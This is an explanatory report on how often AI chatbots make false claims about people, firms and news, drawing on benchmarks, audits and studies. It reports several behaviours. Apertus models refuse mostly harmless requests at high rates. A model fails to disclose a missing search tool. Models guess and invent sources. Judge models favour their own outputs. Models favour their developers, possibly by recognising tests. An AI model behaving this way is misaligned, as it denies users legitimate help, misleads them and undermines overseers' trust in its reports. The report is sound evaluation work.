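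The best automatic checkers in late 2026 fall well short of the 90% and 95% in the example. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the checker GauntletScore, tested it on 29,320 claims from a public benchmark. It passed 82% of the supported claims and caught 77% of the unsupported ones. These rates average 79.5%, level with the best published result. One of the commercial models it uses passed 89% and caught 67% on its own. If 3% of claims were false, GauntletScore would flag a fifth of all claims, and only about 12% of the flagged claims would be false.

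Results vary widely with the type of text, so these averages will not fit every audit. In the part of the benchmark that compares full-length news articles with mostly correct summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and the single model caught 21. The errors that only GauntletScore caught were mostly single wrong details, such as two sides swapped, and role errors take the same form. The benchmark supplies the relevant document with each claim, but an auditor's checker must first find the right court record and confirm that it concerns the right person.

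Checkers have biases as well. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, now outdated, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. All five misjudged claims worded as facts more often than claims worded as opinions. This is a problem for audits because chatbots usually present accusations as facts. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Auditors should send the claims a checker declines to classify to a human reader, because dropping them may leave the easier ones.

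A judge model may also favour its own answers or those of related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges preferred answers from models in their own family. This research covers ratings of quality, and the bias may be weaker when a judge only compares a claim with a court record, but using a judge from another company is an easy precaution.

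Earlier work in the same conversation can make a judge more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models look for errors in correct solutions to mathematics problems. When the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of another solution, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with a conversation of similar length about something else. The models showed no detectable improvement at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and had only raised their threshold for reporting an error. If the same happens with claims about people, a judge that works through a long list in one conversation could miss more false accusations as it goes. The auditor should start a new conversation for each claim, and do the same when measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

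## Measured error rates for people

Nobody appears to have published the most useful figure, which would be the share of false claims among those a current chatbot with web search makes about randomly chosen people, with every claim checked. Developers publish scores on factual questions, and a few researchers have tested how models respond to particular names.

### OpenAI's test on public figures

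PersonQA is an in-house OpenAI test that asks a model questions about people and compares the answers with publicly available facts. It measures accuracy and hallucination rate, which is how often the model is wrong when it attempts an answer (alby13, 2025, *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests*).

GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19% in February 2025, according to Techzine. Two months later, OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for o3 and o4-mini gave these results:

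| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

All three are reasoning models, which work through a question at length before they answer. The newer o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also more wrong ones. Techzine reports that OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more assertions in general, and that the company did not know why.

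These figures also give a rough guess rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not answer correctly. If the hallucination rate is a share of attempted answers, as alby13 describes it, the guess rate is about 17% for o1 and 71% for o3. If the hallucination rate is instead a share of all questions, the guess rates are about 30% and 80%. Either way, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but was much less likely to decline the rest.

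OpenAI still reported PersonQA results in August 2025, when its two open-weight gpt-oss models had hallucination rates of about 50%. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different test, based on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

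This test is closer to real use than a list of prepared questions, but it is less informative about people because the conversations can be about anything. The conversations come from cases where a model had already failed, and OpenAI warns that the error rates should be much higher than those in ordinary use. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. Readers could easily mistake these figures for the share of false statements in everyday answers. Neither figure is comparable with a PersonQA score.

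Another test in the same card gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra. A user who looks up a stranger and gets no such warning may assume that the answer came from the web.

PersonQA leaves out most of what a reputational audit needs. It covers people with public facts to check, so it offers little guidance about a dentist or a shop manager. The two published figures count a wrong birthplace and a false criminal conviction as equal errors, and do not separate famous people from obscure ones or English from other languages. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI has not released the questions.

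### Guess rates on general knowledge

AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, provides more recent figures comparing several developers. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the guess rate, with partly wrong answers counted as neither correct nor wrong.

Artificial Analysis published the first figure below in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the other three in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

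| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None given | 4% |

Astra's figure of 59% is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly, so its share of false answers across the whole test is lower. The difference can be large. GPT-5.5, an older model, answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 86%, according to The Decoder. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of the whole test, which is less than half its guess rate.

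Models with the same guess rate can make very different numbers of errors. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.8% of the questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. A model with that accuracy and a guess rate of 59% would be wrong on about 17% of all questions. With the same guess rate but only 40% accuracy, a model would be wrong on about 35%.

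For an obscure person, though, the two measures are almost the same. A model with no information about someone can answer a specific question correctly only by luck, so the guess rate covers nearly every question. If models behaved as they do on AA-Omniscience, Astra would wrongly answer more than half of the specific questions about such a person, and Gemini 4 Argon about one in 25. They may behave differently, because the test covers general facts and developers often train models to be more careful about private individuals.

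Guess rates have moved in different directions at different companies. When GPT-5.5 came out, The Decoder reported guess rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The newer Gemini models guess far less, Astra guesses less than GPT-5.5 did, and Opus 5.5 guesses more than Opus 4.7. Differences in effort may explain some of this, but the low Gemini figures show that a model can have large gaps in its knowledge and still rarely guess. That is consistent with the theory, since the lower bound from facts seen once applies only to base models.

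### A private person and a nonexistent lawsuit

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Before the release of version 1.5, its safety team tested whether the models would defame private people. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario behind the test, in which a user looks up a real person and receives damaging information that is partly wrong.

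The test had two parts. In one, the testers used a two-stage prompt to lead the model towards a nonexistent lawsuit and checked whether it would treat the case as real and make up details. In the other, they looked for biographies that contained enough correct information to identify a private person but were wrong about that person's life. They ran both parts in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. They chose Serbian as a low-resource language (one with relatively little training text).

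The models refused most requests for a biography, although results varied a lot between names and languages. When they did answer, they added disclaimers or wrote something too vague to connect with a real person. They also rejected the nonexistent lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian. Xu and colleagues did not consider this serious enough to block the release, because they judged the models better than other widely used open ones.

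This is the most direct published test of a false accusation against a private person, but the report doesn't give an error rate, any counts, the number of names tested or the wording of the prompts. Without counts, "almost every time" could mean 19 attempts in 20 or 199 in 200. The testers also questioned the models directly, not through a product built on them.

The refusals may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of mostly harmless requests that sound harmful, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% of requests after its first stage of post-training and 81.5% in its final version. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these requests should be refused, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. A model with such a strong tendency to refuse will often decline to discuss a stranger, whether or not it can recognize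 a false accusation. The developers had also removed personal information from the training data, which would leave the models with less information about private people.

Rejecting a false assumption is a different skill from declining to discuss someone, and leading models still fail at it fairly often. On a test of questions with false assumptions, Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0% of the time, according to hugobowne. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 76.0% of the time, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 56.7% of the time. The questions were not specifically about people, and Anthropic had made the test harder than its previous version.

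### Errors in other languages

Serbian was also the exception in another Apertus test, in which the models reliably warned users about harmful health advice only in the other four languages. The weakness therefore seems to lie in how the models handle Serbian rather than anything particular to lawsuits or names.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* tested fourteen models on texts about invented entities. Its scores imply that every model accepted a larger share of the Chinese texts than of the English ones. The gap was wide for some open models, such as Qwen3-30B, which accepted about 23% of the Chinese texts and about 1% of the English ones. GPT-5.4 accepted about 2% of the Chinese texts and none of the English ones.

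The models had to decide whether someone had inserted an error into a text about real entities. GPT-5.4 scored 63% in Chinese and 71% in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% and 85%. The language gap therefore depends heavily on the model, although here too the two sets of texts differed in more than language.

ECLeKTic, a Google dataset, more closely matches the case of a person known mainly in one country. Its questions cover 12 languages and draw on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so a model may have read a fact in one language and must produce it in another. Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and "unsure" to 55.2%, according to hugobowne. If it answered the rest correctly, its accuracy was about 33% and its guess rate about 18%. Similarly, a Tübingen journalist with a good record in German newspapers may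 be nearly unknown to a chatbot that answers in English. Whether the chatbot harms him then depends on how readily it guesses.

### Ranking a true fact against false ones

Another approach measures how strongly a model associates a name with a fact, rather than checking the chatbot's written answer. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a dataset for this called WikiMem. It contains more than 5,000 template sentences for expressing 243 properties of people in Wikidata, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions.

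To test whether a model associates Simone de Beauvoir with Paris as her birthplace, the method works as follows:

1. It writes the fact in eleven ways, one plain sentence and ten paraphrases.
2. It makes false versions of each sentence by replacing Paris with 100 other birthplaces from Wikidata.
3. It calculates how improbable the model finds each sentence and corrects for effects that have nothing to do with this particular person.
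4. It ranks the results. The model passes on a given wording if the true value comes first.

The measure of improbability is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the successive pieces of a sentence, so a lower NLL means a more expected sentence. The corrected score for a person h and a value v is

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

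Here h₀ is a generic subject ("This person"), and h′ is a scrambled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the real name replaces "This person". The second measures how much of that increase a similar-looking name would produce.

Staufer sets α to 1. The two terms for the generic subject then cancel, which leaves a simpler formula:

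s(h, v) = average NLL(h′, v) − NLL(h, v)

A value's score is its average NLL after the scrambled names minus its NLL after the real name, so a value doesn't rank high merely because it is common. If "biologist" has an average NLL of 5 after the scrambled names and 3 after the real name, its score is 2. If "actor" has an NLL of 2 after both, its score is 0, and it ranks below "biologist" even though the model gives "actor" a higher probability.

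It does not remove all the clues in a name. Unlike "Enaj", "Jane" suggests a woman, so the correct sex can still score well even when the model knows nothing about the Jane in question. A surname typical of one country could likewise raise the score of the correct nationality.

### Well-known and lesser-known people

Staufer applied the method to 200 people and 15 open models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. Half of the people had a strong presence on the web and half a weak one, as measured by the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. The test used only five of the 243 properties: occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. Under the strict definition, a model had memorized a fact only if the true value came first in all eleven wordings. The table gives average rates for three of the models.

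| Model | Well-known people | Lesser-known people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% |

Every model did better with the well-known group, as early ChatGPT did in the FActScore results. The gap here is smaller, perhaps because the easier properties include some that a model can guess from a person's name. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so they were better documented than most of the population.

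The strict definition strongly affects the results. When one successful wording was enough, Llama 3.1 8B passed for more than 80% of the facts about well-known people. Staufer suggests that this looser count may fit European data-protection law better, because some users will see a fact even if it surfaces under only some wordings.

Llama 3.1 70B retained less about lesser-known people than the smaller 8B version (18.7% against 22.4%), although larger models tended to show a stronger preference for the facts they did retain. Mistral Small had memorized no facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. When Staufer questioned it by hand about five of them, with hints from Wikipedia, it produced only generalities. Its developers may have filtered its training data or removed duplicates from it.

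Adding true facts about a person before the test sentence lowered the scores in every model. Staufer attributes this to the extra context making more continuations plausible, which lowers the probability of the true one. An auditor who adds a town or a profession to distinguish two people with the same name may therefore change how likely the model is to produce other facts.

These results show which people a model has less information about, but they don't measure how often it makes false claims. A model that fails to rank the true birthplace first might decline to answer or name the wrong town, and its guess rate determines how often it does each.

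### Two letters and a name

WikiMem requires the probability of a complete sentence, but commercial chat APIs give probabilities only for text the model writes. Staufer and Morehouse therefore turned the test into a completion exercise for LMP2, their browser tool for self-audits. The tool sends an unfinished sentence such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" with an instruction to output only the corrected last word. An answer of "Hogwarts" counts towards Hogwarts as the residence.

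The user enters the true value, and the tool sends only its first two characters, along with 20 random two-character beginnings. It sends each of these 21 beginnings in five wordings, so a property with one true value takes 105 requests. The tool ranks the answers by how often each came up and how probable it was, giving more weight to frequency. It also calculates a confidence score, which is high when the answers converge on one value.

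To check the method, the researchers ran it on eight models with 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, as expected if the models had learned something about them. For public figures, precision (the share of selected values that were right) was often above 80% for sensitive facts such as religion, party membership and sexual orientation, but often below 10% for net worth.

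*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) found that high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. Several models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a telephone number, most obviously for invented names. Only Ministral 8B spread its answers almost evenly for those names.

The researchers then had 303 residents of 19 EU countries test GPT-4o with their own names. The participants chose which features to try and judged the results themselves. Overall, 45% of the top answers were correct. On 11 of the 50 available features, accuracy was at least 60%:

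| Feature | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% |

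Two of the eleven results are based on eight people or fewer. The result for killings is also less remarkable than it looks, because "0" is the right answer for almost everyone and models tended to give it by default.

### Whether GPT-4o knew these people

This evidence falls well short of showing that GPT-4o knows the eye colour of ordinary Europeans. A correct answer can come from a memory of the person, from clues in the name, or from what is true of most people. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the output alone cannot distinguish these. The pattern of right and wrong answers can still show which explanation fits best.

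Clues in the name explain much of the list. A first name usually reveals a person's sex, and a full name often suggests a nationality and native language. Participants who thought their name revealed their background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for those with common ones (50.0%). If GPT-4o were recalling individuals, a rare name should have helped, because fewer people share it.

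The best evidence of memorization is that accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for other facts. But this comparison pools different features. Participants said their sex or gender was online in 87% of cases, and a model can guess that from a name without having seen a web page about the person.

Features that are often online but hard to guess make a better test. The published counts for four of them, all connected with education or work, are these:

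| Feature | People who chose it | Said it was online | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 30 | 25 | 2 |
| Academic degree | 23 | 20 | 4 |
| Field of work | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Employer | 7 | 4 | 1 |

In total, 60 of the 75 facts were online, but GPT-4o got only 8 of the 75 right, which suggests that it memorized little about these people. The format explains some of the failures because it often cuts answers to a single word, making job titles and company names harder to get right.

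Dates of birth show the same pattern. For famous people, GPT-4o's precision was at least 83%, and the chance of guessing a full date is less than one in 35,000. Even if the first two digits revealed the day, luck could not explain this precision, so the model must have learned those dates. GPT-4o was right for two of the 44 participants who tried the same feature.

Staufer and Morehouse offer one argument that GPT-4o was not simply guessing people's eye colour: its accuracy stayed fairly high for blue eyes. A model that always answered "brown" would do well with brown-eyed people and badly with everyone else. They call this analysis exploratory and accept that clues in the names might explain the result. A Scandinavian surname, for instance, makes blue eyes more likely.

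The two-letter method is another possible explanation. The tool's random beginnings always contain at least one vowel, so none of them can be "bl", "br" or "gr". A prompt about eye colour that ends in "bl" therefore appears only when the participant has entered a value such as "blue", and any model that knows the names of colours can complete it. The comparison with "This person" should remove some of this advantage, but the ranking still gives more weight to how often an answer appears. The hint would help most with features that have few possible values, such as eye and hair colour, and much less with height or birthday, and GPT-4o did badly on both of those.

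Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating each test with the same true value and the same two letters, but with the name of another participant of the same sex and nationality. If accuracy for eye colour stayed at 72%, it would not depend on information about the individual. Any drop would measure how much it does. The invented names in the original study could not serve as this control, because invented people have no true eye colour.

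For most of the eleven features, then, GPT-4o was more likely guessing from the name, with help from common values and perhaps the two letters, than remembering facts about the person. It may have remembered a few of the participants, since its confidence scores fell into two clusters and some people have far more about them online than others. A guess can still do harm, because someone who reads that a named neighbour is gay may believe it whether the model remembered a web page or guessed.

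More than half of the top answers were wrong, but the instruction demanded a completed word and gave ChatGPT no natural way to decline. In an ordinary chat, it might have said that it did not know where one of these people works. The probes also use only English and the Latin alphabet, so they do not test whether other models share Apertus's weakness in Serbian.

They are even less informative about false accusations, because participants tended to avoid sensitive features when the tool displayed the full list. Only 3 of the 303 asked what GPT-4o would say about their criminal convictions.

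## Measured error rates for companies and news events

Claims about companies are easier to check than claims about private people because listed firms must publish accounts, which auditors can compare with a model's answers. The best measurements therefore concern financial figures. There is much less evidence about claims that damage a firm's reputation, such as an invented lawsuit or product recall.

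### Financial figures with the filings at hand

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents each write a memo on 30 public companies for every quarter from 2023 to 2025, producing 1,440 memos. The agents received each company's official filings and did not search the web. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared them with the same filings. It counted a claim as an error only if the filings directly contradicted it for the same period, measure and accounting basis.

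| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos with at least one | Errors per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

Fewer than two claims in a hundred were wrong, but about four memos in ten contained an error. Codex had the highest share of wrong claims but the lowest share of memos with an error, because its errors were concentrated in fewer memos. If they had been spread at random, about 1 − (1 − 0.0177)^63.2, or 68%, of its memos would have contained at least one. In a third of its errors, Codex said a company had not disclosed a figure that it had in fact disclosed. One memo on Home Depot contained this error about sales growth in three sections, although the earnings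 release gave an increase of 0.8%.

The true error rates are probably higher than the measured ones. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions that the program had found, so it raised few false alarms. To learn how many errors it missed, they also checked claims it had passed, but the published draft has only placeholders for those results. The program also left 5% to 11% of claims unsettled. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found that agents had presented events from after the quarter as established facts, and the program tends to leave such claims unsettled.

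These conditions were favourable because each agent had the right documents about a well-documented company. Al Ameen's models also had the relevant records but did much worse, partly because many of the questions were about information that firms don't publish.

### Revenue figures from memory

Older models often failed on basic company facts when they had no documents to consult. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collected 197,011 revenue figures for 17,621 US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022. It asked models for a company's revenue in a given year and accepted any answer within 10% of the true figure. Llama 3 70B was right for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995.

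Models gave more correct figures for larger companies, and also more wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct figure by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong one by about 1.2. Both could rise because the model more often gave no figure for small companies. GPT-4o and two smaller models showed the same pattern.

This fits the finding that a model may answer because it recognizes a name, even if it lacks the particular fact. A model may therefore invent more figures about a moderately well-known company than about one it has never encountered. Current models may behave differently, and results from revenue questions don't show how readily a model would invent a fraud case.

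### Broken citations for Hungarian firms

*Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (Varga, 2026) tested what language models cite when asked about businesses. Zoltán Varga, the preprint's only author, lists his affiliation as Neural Awareness, Budapest. He chose 50 prominent Hungarian companies and local branches of global firms, such as OTP Bank and Siemens Hungary, and 50 small businesses. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a 2024 version of GPT-4o seven questions in Hungarian about each business, once per model, for a total of 1,400 runs. Both models answered through the API without web search, and every question required a web address or document identifier.

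A program then tested the 2,062 sources in the answers without using AI. It requested each web address and looked up each publication identifier in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Varga counted a source as fabricated if the check failed for any reason. The rate was 26% for questions about audit results, 38% for company registration details, and 57% for regulatory proceedings and fines. Overall it was 46%, but the failures were of several kinds:

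| Result of the check | Sources | Share of all sources |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted as fabricated | 1,116 | 54% |
| Site answered that the page does not exist | 478 | 23% |
| No connection | 298 | 14% |
| Site refused access or rejected the request | 155 | 8% |
| Server error | 15 | 1% |

Only the 478 missing pages are reasonably clear failures, and some of those may have existed once. Varga acknowledges that refused requests, server errors and timeouts do not prove fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate links that have gone dead from addresses that never existed. The archive is incomplete, so this method can misclassify links. When the researchers opened addresses of unknown status in an automated browser, 89% either were live or blocked the browser.

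A statement can be true even if the web address cited for it is invented. For example, a model might correctly give a firm's registration number and then make up a link to the register. Varga's program did not check whether the statements about the firms were true or whether the working pages supported them.

The results on regulatory questions are still worrying for a firm's reputation. Of the 478 missing pages, 248 were on the websites of Hungary's competition authority, data-protection authority, central bank and courts. Some of these links may have accompanied invented fines, and others a statement that the firm had a clean record or a suggestion about where to look. Varga has published the full answers, so another researcher could count the false accusations.

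The comparison between firms has a similar weakness. The failure rate was 53% for prominent firms and 38% for small ones, which resembles Shah and colleagues' finding about large companies. But Claude supplied 1,881 of the 2,062 sources, so the result mostly describes one model. The significance tests also treat several links from the same answer as independent.

When a financial agent makes a claim that its own research doesn't support, the claim is often still true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) first checks agents' claims against their own research, then checks the unsupported ones against outside evidence. Depending on the system, between 43% and 91% of the unsupported claims were true.

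### Wrong login addresses

A model makes a false statement about a company when it gives a user the wrong login address. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked a model for the login pages of 50 brands and received 131 hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the site). The brands did not control 34% of them. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered, parked or inactive, so a criminal might be able to take them over, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

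SC Media reports that the model was GPT-4.1 and that Perplexity's first source for the Wells Fargo login page was a phishing site. The 34% is a share of hostnames, so it does not measure how many brands had a wrong address or how many users would see one. It is also weak evidence about errors in telephone numbers or street addresses.

### How models describe their own developers

AI companies are a special case because their own products answer questions about them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their developers' controversies. They registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance, then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. The models discussed the stories in response to 25 kinds of prompt, such as a request for context or for advice on dealing with the company. Judge models scored the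 language, content and completeness of each answer without being told which model had written it.

Comparing scores directly would be unfair, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favourable to every company. Finke and Casper therefore estimated how favourably a company's models would discuss its bad news if they treated it like any other company's. If that estimate is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the models actually score 0.60, the company's partiality is 0.15.

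Partiality was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. All four results were very unlikely to be due to chance. The values for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero. In one example, Grok read a blog post saying it had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When the user asked how to change their dealings with xAI, Grok answered, "No changes needed."

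That answer is lenient advice rather than a false statement, and the scores measure favourable treatment, not accuracy. The experiment also does not show what causes the favourable treatment. Developers may have trained for it deliberately or caused it by accident, for example by training on text written by their own employees. At all four companies with an effect, the newest model was the least partial. These models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognizing a test.

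In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed most of the tasks by testing Claude.

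Both studies found favouritism in Claude and none in Gemini, but their results differ for OpenAI's models. The effect Finke and Casper found for OpenAI was the smallest of the four, and forecasting is a very different task from discussing a scandal.

The result for Meta may depend on testing models rather than the product. *Relative Bias* (2025) compares answers to ten sensitive questions about Meta. Answers from the company's public chatbot, which ran on Llama 4, differed clearly from those of other models, while answers from the openly available version of Llama 4 did not. Instructions or filters in the chatbot could explain this. But the test was very small and measured only difference from other models, so it does not show that the chatbot's answers were too favorable to Meta.

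### Journalists' ratings of answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest tests of AI assistants' answers about current events. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They worked in 14 languages and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

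Without knowing which assistant had written them, 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to extra local questions. They judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. For each criterion, they recorded no problem, some problem or a significant problem. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader, given the facts on the day of the answer.

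Of the answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some size. Sourcing was the most common cause:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Accuracy, the more useful measure for someone worried about false statements, was a significant problem in 20% of answers overall and in 18% to 22% for each assistant. Gemini's poor overall result therefore came from its sources rather than from more frequent factual errors. Context was a significant problem in 14% of answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy.

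Some errors concerned named people and organizations. ChatGPT credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with a minister's description of a minerals deal. Perplexity invented a quotation from Birmingham City Council about a strike. A court had quashed the murder conviction of Peter Sullivan, a British man, after 38 years. ChatGPT stated that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but they had begun reinvestigating during his appeal. The BBC's reviewer called the answer "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

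Outdated information was among the most common errors. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Error rates varied widely between questions. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the block. The request may have caused some of the sourcing problems, because it pushed the assistants towards particular outlets. Project teams reviewed every significant problem the journalists reported, which guards against exaggeration but not against errors the journalists missed.

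The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results can indicate a trend. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. The first round had only 362 answers and the second 237, so the fall in significant inaccuracies could easily be due to chance. The questions also changed, and the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants.

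The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures cover systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now far behind the leading models.

### Elections and the hours after an attack

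In one clear error from the broadcasters' report, Portugal's public broadcaster asked Copilot who had won the legislative elections, and Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025. One example is not enough to estimate an error rate for elections. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics found invented scandals in Bing Chat's answers in 2023, but that product has since changed too much for those results to describe current chatbots.

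An audit of election answers would need separate error rates for practical facts, such as polling dates, and for claims about candidates, because a wrong date could keep someone from voting, while an invented scandal could turn many voters against a candidate. The audit would also need to run throughout the campaign, because the candidates and the available web pages change.

The broadcasters' study is even less informative about the risk that a chatbot will name an innocent person as the culprit in the first hours after an attack. The organizers had to settle the questions well before the test, so they included few developing stories, on which they expected assistants to do worse. The 20% figure for inaccuracy is therefore not a reliable estimate of that risk.

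To measure that risk, auditors would have to prepare their questions before any attack and start asking them within minutes of the first reports. They would need to repeat the questions as the news changed and record when a wrong name disappeared from the answers. Until the police named someone, the correct answer would be that the attacker's identity was unknown, and a chatbot that guessed the right name would still have made an unsupported accusation.

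### Which figures can be compared

The percentages in these studies look alike but count different things.

| Study | Denominator | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Claims | The filings contradict the claim | 1.2–1.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Memos | The memo contains at least one such claim | 37–41% |
| Shah and colleagues | Questions | Llama 3 70B gives no figure for 2017, or one at least 10% off | 46% |
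| Varga | Citations | The address or identifier fails a check | 46% |
| Netcraft | Hostnames | The brand does not control the site | 34% |
| EBU and BBC | Answers | A journalist finds a significant inaccuracy | 20% |

Comparisons within a study are the safest. The four assistants in the broadcasters' test answered the same questions, and the four agents in Luo and colleagues' test worked from the same filings. Even so, small differences mean little, such as the gaps of up to about four points between the agents' memo rates.

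Luo and colleagues' error rate for memos and the broadcasters' rate for news answers both count whole texts, but they use different standards. A memo, which contained about 54 claims on average, failed if one number was wrong, while a news answer failed only if the inaccuracy could materially mislead. Luo and colleagues also reported a rate for individual claims, as did OpenAI for ChatGPT with web search, where 4.5% to 12.9% of claims were incorrect. ChatGPT had to find its own sources and answered questions on every subject, so the difference between these rates does not show that Luo and colleagues' agents would make fewer errors on the same task.

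None of these studies measures how often models invent lawsuits, recalls or investigations, such as the attorney general's lawsuit that Wolf River Electric says an AI Overview invented. They also don't cover how accurate current chatbots are about small private firms, whose owners have the fewest public records to use in contradicting a false answer.

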